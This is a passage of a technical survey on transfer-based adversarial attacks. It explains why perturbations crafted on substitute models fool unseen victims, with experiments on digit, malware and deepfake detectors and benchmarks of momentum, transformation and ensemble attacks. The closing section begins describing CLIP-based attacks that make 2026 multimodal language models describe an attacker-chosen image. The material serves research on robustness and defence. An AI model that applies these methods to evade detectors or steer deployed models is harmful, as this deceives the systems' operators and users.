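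For an l-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method gives the best step. In the example, both components of the substitute's gradient are positive, so the step is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the victim's loss by 1, as much as a white-box attack would. How close a substitute comes to a white-box attack can therefore depend on the norm used for the budget.

### The variance of the substitute's loss

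The third quantity is the variance of the substitute's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains the substitute on different training sets D from the same source:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

If three retrained substitutes give losses of 1, 2 and 3 for an image, the variance is 14/3 − 4 ≈ 0.67. If they give 1.9, 2 and 2.1, it is below 0.01. Demontis and colleagues measure this variance, although it doesn't appear in the formula for the victim's loss, because an iterated attack climbs to a peak of the substitute's loss. If retraining on similar data moves the peaks, the victim, which was trained on its own data, probably doesn't share the peak the attacker found.

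Gradient size and variance can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, because they depend on the scale of a model's logits. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gradients ten times as long, but it also makes the gap between the correct label's logit and the others ten times as large and does not move the decision boundary. Gradient alignment does not depend on this scale, so an attacker can use it to compare substitutes trained with different algorithms.

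### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The approximation holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the victim's loss is nearly linear. If the victim's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error is at most βε²/2. In the example with β = 1, a budget of 0.5 gives a predicted increase of 0.6 and an error of no more than 0.125. With a budget of 2, the predicted increase is 2.4 but the error could be as large as 2. The possible error equals the prediction when

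$$\epsilon=\frac{2\,\|\nabla_x L_v\|_2\cos t}{\beta}$$

which is 2.4 in the example. If the alignment were 0.02 instead of 0.6, as it is between some ImageNet networks, this limit would fall to 0.08. The formula is therefore least reliable for networks with nearly perpendicular gradients.

A transferred attack can even outperform a white-box one, which is impossible under the linear formula. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother substitutes, on which an iterated attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum. The formula also does not account for the permitted range of the input. This matters when the features are binary, because the smallest possible change to a feature is then its whole range.

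### Experiments on digits and malware

In their first set of experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 8s from 9s in MNIST. Each victim learned from 5,900 images and each substitute from 5,900 different ones. The substitutes were trained on the images' original labels, so the attacker sent no queries. The attacks had l2 budgets of up to 5, and they averaged the results over ten splits of the data.

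The researchers used linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method) and small neural networks as both victims and substitutes. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, only as victims because random forests have no gradients. They trained a simple and a complex version of each model. To make the simple version, they strengthened the regularisation (a training penalty on large weights) for most algorithms and limited the depth of the trees for random forests.

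For each learning algorithm that could be attacked directly, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool with a white-box attack than the complex one. The simple versions also made better substitutes on average, most clearly at a budget of 2. Their loss varied less between training sets, and their gradients were better aligned with the victims'. The difference in transfer between simple and complex substitutes was statistically significant for every algorithm.

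Adversarial examples from the simple substitutes transferred almost as well when the substitutes were trained on only 20% of the data, or 1,180 images. For this easy task, the attacker needed no queries and little data, although the images came from the same collection as the victim's.

Alignment was a good predictor at a budget of 1, where the linear approximation should be most accurate. Demontis and colleagues divided the victim's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack, and this ratio correlated significantly with alignment across the pairs of models. Alignment can be computed without running an attack, using one gradient from each model per image.

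Small perturbations made on most of the substitutes also fooled the random forests. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Thresholds this low are common when a pixel is nearly always black in one class. Because an l2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, the attack is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree.

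The other experiments used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The researchers described each app by 5,000 binary features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, and used 30,000 apps to train the victims and substitutes. They attacked 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each, but didn't remove any, since removing features might stop the malware from working. They measured how many of these apps escaped detection with the victim's threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps.

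Simple substitutes again worked better than complex ones. But the random forests were much more robust than in the digit experiments, because adding a few features is unlikely to affect most of the trees in a forest. How vulnerable random forests are to transfer therefore depends on whether the attack changes many features slightly or a few features completely.

A practical disadvantage of simple substitutes is that fooling them takes larger perturbations. When the researchers altered digits to fool simple support vector machines, the changes were visible, and much larger than those needed to fool complex ones.

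### Slightly robust substitutes

Adversarial training also makes a model smoother, and a small amount of it can greatly improve a substitute. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 networks trained to resist perturbations up to a given l2 norm, the training budget. They used each network to make targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. That allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to about 24, far larger than a training budget of 0.1 or 1.

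The table shows the share of all 1,000 images that the victim classified as the chosen label. The attacker maximised either the logit of the chosen label or the cross-entropy version of the targeted objective. The figures for convolutional networks are averages over eight victims. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match images with captions.

| Training budget of the substitute | Logit: convolutional | Logit: ViT | Logit: CLIP | Cross-entropy: convolutional | Cross-entropy: ViT | Cross-entropy: CLIP |
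|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |

The best amount of adversarial training for a substitute depends on both the victim and the attack. Springer and colleagues conclude that a training budget of about 0.1 is best against convolutional victims. This holds when the attack uses the logit objective, but with cross-entropy a budget of 1 did better on average. Under both objectives, ViT and CLIP were easier to fool with the substitute trained at a budget of 1. Against adversarially trained victims, ordinary substitutes failed, and success increased with the substitute's robustness.

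Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. They measure smoothness by the loss's curvature σ, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A lower σ means that the gradient changes less between nearby inputs.

Adversarial training reduces this curvature. It minimises the highest loss within a distance r of each training image, which is the sum of the loss at the image and the largest increase nearby. If the image lies at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the increase comes from the curvature:

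$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma r^2$$

Training with a larger r therefore penalises curvature more strongly. On a smooth substitute, the gradient at the original image remains a good guide over a longer step, and an iterated attack encounters fewer minor peaks.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that as the adversarial training budget grew, the substitute's curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while its alignment with ordinary victims decreased gradually. A little adversarial training therefore makes the substitute much smoother with only a small loss of alignment, but more training reduces alignment further and adds little smoothness.

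Zhang and colleagues believe alignment decreases because adversarial examples do not look like the victim's training data, so the two models learn from increasingly different data. Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust network ignores the non-robust features that ordinary victims rely on, so a perturbation made on it does not change those features. These explanations are compatible, since a network that learns from different data could also learn to use different features.

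To test the idea about training data, Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes on data altered in other ways. Cutmix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing gives some of the correct label's probability to the other classes. Both reduced alignment. Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods that do not alter the data. Jacobian regularisation penalises large derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low even if they change slightly.

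The table gives untargeted transfer rates with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, averaged over four victims for each dataset. Here, an example transfers if both models classified the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. The Cutmix and label smoothing figures are for the strongest setting tested.

| Training of the substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 27.1% |
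| Cutmix | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| Label smoothing | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and Jacobian regularisation | 98.4% | 77.3% |

Label smoothing made the substitutes smoother but still reduced transfer, so the loss of alignment outweighed the gain in smoothness. The methods that produced the most accurate substitutes also gave the worst transfer, which is further evidence that a substitute's accuracy, once reasonably high, is a poor predictor of transfer.

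These results suggest that the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer strongly regularised substitutes does not always hold. Jacobian regularisation produced smoother networks than sharpness-aware minimisation, and they transferred better in all 12 untargeted comparisons on ImageNette but worse in 11 of 12 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation improved alignment with networks trained in many different ways, which may explain its advantage on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods gave the highest average on both datasets.

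They also present a theoretical lower bound on the probability that an example transfers, adapted from earlier work. The bound has the form

$$C-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_v}\sqrt{2-2S}$$

where α is the probability that the attack fails on the substitute, S is the lowest alignment at any input, and c_v depends on the victim's loss and curvature. C combines the other terms, which include both models' error rates and the substitute's curvature. With perfect alignment the square root is zero, so C cannot exceed 1. If the attack nearly always fools the substitute and c_v is small, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the bound is above zero only when S exceeds about 0.5. Typical alignments between ImageNet networks are far lower, so the bound helps to identify relevant factors but cannot predict a transfer rate for such networks.

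### Shared architecture, pretraining and data

Attackers often know something about a victim's design or training, even if they cannot measure its gradients. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, from September 2026, estimates how much different kinds of similarity between substitute and victim improve transfer. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined all four.

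The researchers used each of the 60 detectors to perturb 2,000 manipulated images by up to 8/255 per pixel value, trying to make them pass as authentic. They then tested the images on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 ordered substitute-victim pairs for each attack. The transfer rates include only images that the victim correctly classified as manipulated before the attack.

The study compared AutoAttack, which combined an iterated gradient attack, FAB and an attack that uses no gradients, with a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that averages its objective over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both fooled the substitute more than 99% of the time on average. Across all pairs of different detectors, however, AutoAttack transferred only 7.2% of the time and the Carlini and Wagner version 19.5%.

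To isolate each kind of similarity, the researchers compared matched pairs of detectors. To test the effect of the backbone, for example, they held both detectors' pre-training and training data fixed and compared pairs that had the same backbone to pairs that had different ones. The table gives the differences in transfer rate, in percentage points. Architecture family means that both detectors are convolutional or both are transformers, but with different backbones.

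| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pre-training | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Architecture family | +3.7 | +7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set.

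They suggest that the ranking changes because the attacks exploit different kinds of similarity. Detectors with the same backbone may respond similarly to small local changes in an image, while detectors with the same training history may have learned the same fragile cues. A perturbation that has to survive rotation and rescaling cannot depend much on the exact position of each pixel, which could make it less specific to one backbone and more dependent on patterns learned from the data. But the Carlini and Wagner version also aimed to take images some distance past the detector's threshold, so random transformations may not be the only reason for its different results. The researchers trained each detector only once.

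Transfer depended on how well the substitute matched the victim. There was no significant evidence that one type of detector was a better substitute in general. For example, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was not significantly different from transfer in the opposite direction.

Because of this, an average over many substitutes can make a victim look safer than it is. The researchers also calculated how often at least one example from a pool of substitutes fooled the victim, excluding any substitute that had the victim's backbone or a training set containing all of the victim's manipulated images. With both attacks combined, at least one example succeeded for 64.5% of images on average. By the study's rules, this pool contained 60 or 80 examples per image, depending on the victim's training set. An attacker who cannot test examples on the victim would not know which one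 to send, so 64.5% is an upper limit for such a pool, not an expected success rate.

### The choice of source images

Transfer also varies with the images the attacker starts from. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested 19,025 ImageNet images that five convolutional networks and two vision transformers all classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on each model with projected gradient descent, the Carlini and Wagner attack and an iterated fast gradient sign method with momentum, then tested them on the other six models.

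Across 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each, the highest and lowest transfer rates for the same attack and pair of models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The average perturbation size also differed between samples, by up to 1.01 in l2 norm and 0.03 in l-infinity norm.

The 12.5 points separate the highest and lowest transfer rates among 10,000 samples, and ordinary sampling error would produce a gap of about this size. If the true transfer rate is 50%, the rate in a sample of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 such rates are typically nearly eight standard deviations apart, or about 12 points. Two studies that each use one sample would usually differ by less than 5 points. A difference of a few points between attacks tested on different sets of 1,000 images may therefore be due to the choice of images.

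The difference is much larger if the images are not chosen at random. Ozbulak and colleagues classed 9,615 of the images as fragile because random noise or a change in contrast made at least one of the models misclassify them. Examples made by projected gradient descent on ResNet-50 transferred to VGG-16 at a rate of 51% for the fragile images and 15% for the others. The comparison is partly circular, since VGG-16 was one of the models used to decide which images were fragile. Some of the transferred examples may also have fooled the victim only because the image was sensitive to any disturbance.

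Attackers can identify many vulnerable images without this test. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives two labels nearly equal probability. For projected gradient descent, this ratio correlated at 0.58 with the number of model pairs between which an image's adversarial examples transferred, and at −0.64 with the l2 norm of the perturbation needed. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, an image with a high ratio has a small lead to overcome, so a smaller increase in loss is enough to change its label. Excluding images with very high or very low ratios reduced the largest difference between random samples from 12.5 to 7.6 points, so the ratio can also help make comparisons fairer.

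### What an outsider can measure

An attacker without access to the victim can still measure several of these predictors on the substitute, including its accuracy, its smoothness, the variance of its loss over several training sets, and how often the attack fools it. The attacker can also calculate the ratio of its top two probabilities for each image. A near-tie on the substitute does not guarantee one on the victim, but checking several different models makes the estimate depend less on any one model.

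The attacker cannot measure the size of the victim's gradient or its alignment with the substitute's gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead measure alignment among substitutes of the same architecture trained in different ways, and choose a training method that aligns well with the others. They use the triangle inequality for angles to justify extending the results to unknown victims. This justification is weak when gradients are far apart. If two substitutes are 80° apart and one of them is 80° from the victim, the other could be anywhere from 0° to 160° from the victim. Their measured transfer rates to other architectures are better evidence that the method works.

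The attacker can also measure transfer on validation models, like those that Liu, Zhang and Zhang used to choose perturbation sizes. This predicts transfer to the real victim better when the validation models resemble it, so public information about the victim's backbone, pre-training or data helps the attacker. In the deepfake study, a match in one of these added between 3 and 22 points, depending on the attack. A developer who fine-tunes a publicly available model may therefore help attackers by naming that model.

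## Which changes to the attack make its perturbations transfer better?

An attack can overfit to the substitute, finding a perturbation that raises the substitute's loss but not the victim's. The main remedies are to average gradients over attack steps, altered copies of the image or several substitutes, or to disturb the network's internal features instead of its output.

### More steps on one substitute

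Kurakin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that single-step attacks were the best choice against a black-box victim because iterated attacks transferred less often. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found much the same with four undefended ImageNet networks, using each as the substitute for the other three. The iterated fast gradient sign method fooled the substitute almost every time, while the single-step method fooled it 55–73% of the time, but the iterated method transferred less often in 10 of the 12 pairs. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the iterated attack transferred 22.8% of the time and the single-step attack 28.2%.

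Both attacks had the same l-infinity budget, but the single step moves every pixel by the full ε, while the iterated version takes T steps of ε/T, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. With ε = 16 and ten steps, a pixel whose gradient is positive seven times and negative three times moves by only 1.6 × (7 − 3) = 6.4. This would explain why, in Zhang and Li's experiments, the iterated attack changed pixels only a little more than half as much as the single step.

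Later work suggests that this difference in size explains part of the gap. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found that, with a fixed step size, more steps increased transfer, and with enough steps the iterated attack transferred better than the single-step attack. The iterated attack's transfer rate also correlated strongly with the l2 norm of the perturbation. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended networks by 6.9% on average, for an attack that already used momentum and transformed inputs.

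But *Adapting Step-size* (2023) found that the plain iterated attack transferred less often as the number of steps grew. Step size may explain the different results. With steps of ε/T, adding steps only makes each step shorter, while with a fixed step size it lets more pixels reach the limit. The early comparisons probably overstated how much iterating reduces transfer, but plain iteration is still a poor way to find perturbations that transfer.

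### Averaging gradients over steps

Dong and colleagues added momentum to the iterated attack. Instead of following the current gradient, the attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated attack. Dividing each new gradient by its l1 norm keeps steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the total.

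For example, suppose one pixel's normalised gradient is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps, in some small unit. The plain attack moves the pixel back and forth, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 2, 5 and 4. It stays positive, so the pixel moves in the same direction at all four steps. Momentum therefore smooths out reversals that may reflect minor bumps in the substitute's loss, and it can carry the image past a poor local maximum.

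In Dong and colleagues' experiments with Inception v3 as the substitute, momentum raised the transfer rate from 22.8% to 48.8% on Inception v4 and from 16.2% to 35.6% on ResNet-152. The attack with momentum still fooled the substitute every time. As the example shows, momentum also makes perturbations larger, but size cannot explain the whole gain, because the single-step attack uses the full budget in almost every pixel and still transferred less well than the momentum attack in all 12 pairs.

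Later attacks also average gradients around the current image. Variance tuning adds a correction equal to the average gradient at nearby points minus the gradient at the image. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the attack then follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Other methods search for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high at every nearby point. If the victim's loss resembles a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, an image on a broad peak will still have a high loss on the victim, while an image on a narrow peak may not.

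### Averaging over transformed images

An attack can also compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. With N random transformations T₁, …, T_N, it replaces the gradient in the momentum rule with

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_i(x)),y\big)$$

A network that receives a shifted or resized image behaves like a slightly different network, so the attacker gets a group of related substitutes without training any.

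The diverse inputs method resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. The translation-invariant method blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel to cover many shifted copies of the image without computing a gradient for each. Admix adds a faint image from another class. Block shuffle and rotation cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark compared attacks under controlled conditions. It used 1,000 ImageNet images, an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten steps, usually with ResNet-50 as the substitute. Adding random resizing and padding to the momentum attack raised Inception v3's error rate from 37.4% to 57.1%.

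### Disturbing intermediate features

The last layers of a network turn its features into label scores, and an attack on those scores may exploit details of that conversion. Feature-level attacks instead change the activations of an intermediate layer, on the assumption that different networks compute more similar features there.

The feature importance-aware attack first estimates how much each feature φ_j contributes to the correct label. It randomly masks parts of the image many times, computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each feature, and averages the results to get a weight w_j. Averaging over masks is meant to remove weights that depend on one network's noise. The attack then looks for an image x′ within the budget that minimises

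$$\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x')$$

The perturbation lowers features that support the correct label and raises those that count against it. For example, if two features have weights of 2 and −1, lowering the first by 3 and raising the second by 4 reduces their weighted sum by 10.

In the benchmark, momentum alone gave Inception v3 an error rate of 37.4%, and this attack raised it only to 40.2%. A later version that masks patches of several sizes reached 76.3%, so the choice of weights matters a lot. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that feature-level attacks can slightly reduce success on the substitute while improving transfer, and that they also work with transformed inputs.

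### Attacking several substitutes at once

In 2016, Liu and colleagues proposed attacking several networks together, reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. For a targeted attack with chosen label t, they minimised

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i J_i(x')_t\Big)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

Here J_i(x′)_t is the probability that network i gives to t, the weights α_i sum to 1, and d is the distance from the original image. In practice they set λ to 0, so nothing in the loss kept the perturbation small.

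They used the five ImageNet networks whose gradients they had compared. Each network took a turn as the victim, with the other four as substitutes. The table compares these attacks with attacks on a single substitute, using 100 images that all five networks had classified correctly. Perturbation size is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 255.

| | One substitute | Four substitutes |
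|---|---|---|
| Untargeted transfer rate | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| Untargeted perturbation size | 22.5–23.8 | 17.2–17.8 |
| Targeted transfer rate | 0–4% | 11–46% |
| Targeted perturbation size | 22.9–23.6 | 29.7–31.1 |

With four substitutes, untargeted examples transferred almost every time even though the perturbations were smaller. The targeted perturbations were larger than those made with one substitute, but their size did not explain their success, because enlarging the single-substitute perturbations did not improve transfer.

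Other studies found the same gap between untargeted and targeted transfer. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the momentum attack fooled some victims 87.9% of the time without a target, but at best about 20% of the time with a target. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a team that built targeted examples on single networks reported that other networks almost never gave the chosen label. The gap probably exists because different networks have similar boundaries around the correct label but different labels beyond them.

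Even the substitutes gave the chosen label only 63–99% of the time. The loss is low when the networks' average probability for the label is high, even if one network gives it a low probability. If three networks give the label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.745 and the loss is only 0.29. Averaging the four losses instead would give 1.16, nearly all of it from the fourth network. Dong and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

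Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai, a commercial image-classification service whose models and training data they did not know. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged its answers themselves. Most of the untargeted examples succeeded, whether they were made with VGG-16 alone or with four networks together. For targeted examples made with VGG-16, Clarifai returned irrelevant labels 57% of the time and labels close to the target 2% of the time. For those made with four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. This test was stricter than Papernot and colleagues' attacks on hosted digit classifiers because Liu and colleagues sent no queries to train a substitute, but it used only 100 images per method.

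An attacker who can send the victim a few queries can use them to adjust how much weight each substitute gets when computing the perturbation. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* did this with 20 networks and reports successful targeted attacks after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods.

### How transfer grows with the number of substitutes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the 2016 one, studied the effect of using many more substitutes in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their theory treats the T substitutes as independent draws from a population of models. Let x̂ be the image that minimises the average targeted loss on the substitutes, and x* the image that minimises it over the whole population. Averaging over T random models leaves an error of order 1/√T, so the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks at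 that rate. The population loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the excess loss of x̂ over x* shrinks as 1/T. Four times as many substitutes would halve the distance and quarter the excess loss.

For the cross-entropy loss, they derive an expected excess of about D/(2T), where D is the number of input values and T is the number of substitutes. With a 224 × 224 colour image and 64 substitutes, this is 150,528/128 ≈ 1,176, whereas the losses they measured were roughly between 0 and 10. The result holds as T goes to infinity, so it is of little use for 64 models. The substitutes were also not independent, since all were pre-trained on ImageNet. The researchers accept this and treat the theory only as a sign that the attack converges.

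Their main evidence is experimental. They made targeted examples from 100 images with between 1 and 64 substitutes and a budget of 8/255, then tested them on seven other networks. The success rate followed

$$\text{success rate}=a\log T+C$$

where a and C depend on the victim and C also depends on the target label. Each doubling of the number of substitutes therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If one substitute gave 10% and each doubling added 8 points (invented figures), 64 substitutes would give 58%, and the next 8 points would take another 64. The formula must fail as the rate approaches 100%. For untargeted attacks, they had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend at all, because larger perturbations soon succeeded every time.

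The trend also depended on the attack. With plain momentum, the average gradient shrank as the number of networks grew, because gradients in different directions partly cancelled. If 64 gradients have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, their average is an eighth as long as each one. An attack that uses only the signs of the average gradient can still change the image, but small differences between networks decide many of those signs. The common weakness attack, which is designed to make the substitutes' gradients point in similar directions, avoided the problem. Four members of the team had helped to develop that attack.

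Transforming the inputs also helped. Replacing momentum with random changes to the image's frequencies raised the common weakness attack's success rate by 6 to 26 points across three victims and two target labels. The main drawback of a large ensemble is computation, since each step normally needs a gradient from every substitute. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes this as a practical limit on such attacks.

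### The attacks under equal settings

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the baselines they test it against. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under the same settings, although Wang had helped develop several of them, including variance tuning, Admix and an enhanced form of momentum. The table gives the share of all perturbed images that three victims misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers. The substitute is ResNet-50 except in the last two rows, where four convolutional networks, including VGG-16, serve as substitutes.

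| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, single step | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Fast gradient sign, iterated | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| Search for flat maxima (MEF) | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
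| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Feature importance-aware | 71.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| Feature perturbation and inversion (P2FA) | 97.9% | 43.7% | 83.2% |
| Momentum, four substitutes | – | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Bayesian sampling, four substitutes (MBA) | – | 53.7% | 82.1% |

Momentum, transformed inputs and extra substitutes all still improve transfer. The original feature-level attack improves on momentum against VGG-16 and Swin but not against ViT.

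Many later refinements did not improve on earlier methods. Two gradient-based attacks published after variance tuning reached only 52.9% and 64.6% on VGG-16, and several newer input transformations did worse than random resizing and padding. Wang and colleagues blame this on papers that leave out strong baselines. Their own results give little support for their conclusion that adaptive ensembles outperform simple averaging. AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), fooled ViT 32.1% of the time, about the same as the plain ensemble, and the common weakness attack fooled it only 23.9% of the time. Encouraging similar gradients across substitutes may help only when there are many more than four.

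The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. Attacks that average over many neighbouring points or transformed copies compute several gradients per step, so part of their advantage may come from the extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack uses.

The ranking also changes for targeted attacks, which ran for 300 steps. OPS, the best untargeted attack in the table, made VGG-16 return the chosen label for only 19.7% of images and ViT for 13.0%. L2T, which learns what combination of transformations to apply at each step, reached 80.5% and 41.5%. The plain four-network ensemble never made ViT return the chosen label.

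### From convolutional networks to transformers

ViT was the hardest undefended victim for most attacks that used a convolutional substitute. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other, whereas a convolutional network scans it with small filters, so the two may respond to different details. This makes transfer harder but does not prevent it. In the benchmark, attacks with the same substitute and budget fooled ViT between 7.5% and 90.6% of the time. Changing the substitute can help as much as changing the attack. The momentum attack fooled ViT 75.3% of the time when its substitute was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned so that its gradients more closely matched the data distribution.

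Transfer rates can be much lower on other tasks. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to attack a ViT that distinguishes real images from fake ones. They perturbed 710 fake images by up to 8/255, half the benchmark's limit. The momentum attack fooled each substitute at least 99% of the time but fooled the ViT only 6.8% of the time. Random resizing and padding fooled the ViT 3.8% of the time, and the translation-invariant method 15.1%. Random resizing and padding did worse than momentum here but much better in the benchmark, so an improvement measured on ImageNet may not carry over to another task.

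The paper's own system, ARMOR, reached 39.6%. It uses language models to tune three attacks and mixes the resulting perturbations. It chooses the mixture partly by the victim's confidence in the wrong label, with up to 10,000 queries per image, so the comparison with the older methods does not measure transfer alone. ARMOR's images were also less similar to the originals than those of the three older methods.

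### Fixed budgets and minimum-norm attacks

Nearly all of these methods set a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, which makes attacks easier to compare and lets them continue past the substitute's boundary. In 2016, Liu and colleagues also needed larger perturbations for transfer, and raised their optimiser's learning rate to get them. Dong and colleagues add that an attack that minimises the distance can still exceed a required limit.

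Very small perturbations can also be lost when an image is saved. Wang and colleagues point out that many studies test images with fractional pixel values, whereas a real attacker usually has to save the image as a file. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. DeepFool's average change in Zhang and Li's experiments was 0.49, so rounding could erase much of the perturbation.

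Some attacks combine minimum-norm methods with these ideas. ARMOR includes a Carlini and Wagner attack but restricts it to a fixed budget. In the 2026 study of deepfake detectors, a version of that attack that averages over random transformations transferred more often than AutoAttack, although it also aimed past the detector's threshold. Liao and colleagues combined DeepFool perturbations from several networks, but only to attack those same networks.

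None of the attacks that Wang and colleagues describe builds on DeepFool. Dong and colleagues say that any iterated attack can use momentum, but DeepFool typically stops within three steps, so there are few gradients to average. DeepFool also computes its step length from the current gradient, so replacing that gradient with a running total would require recalculating the length. Averaging DeepFool's gradients over transformed images or several substitutes seems more promising, because it could improve the direction even in a single step. The attacker would still have to lengthen the perturbation to cross the victim's boundary.

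## How well do transfer attacks work on the large models in use in 2026?

The strongest published attacks on commercial models of 2026 succeed on between about half and nearly all images, depending on the victim model. An attack succeeds if the victim describes a picture the attacker chose instead of the original image. Attacks meant to make a model give harmful answers transfer much less often.

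The victims are multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in words. They have no fixed list of labels, so there is no single decision boundary for the attacker to cross. The attacker picks a target image and perturbs a source image to try to make the victim describe both in similar terms. In the 2016 attacks on hosted classifiers, the substitute was a network trained on the victim's answers. Now it is usually a public image-text encoder such as CLIP, so the attacker does not need to query the victim while making the image.

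### Image-text encoders as substitutes

An image encoder f converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so two photographs of cats on a bed end up close together even if their pixels have little in common. The attacker perturbs the source image x so that its embedding points in the same direction as that of the target image x_t:

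$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)$$

A typical multimodal model has its own image encoder and converts the encoder's output into vectors. The language model processes these vectors, not the pixels, together with the user's question. If the perturbation also moves the victim's vectors towards those of the target, the language model will write about the target.

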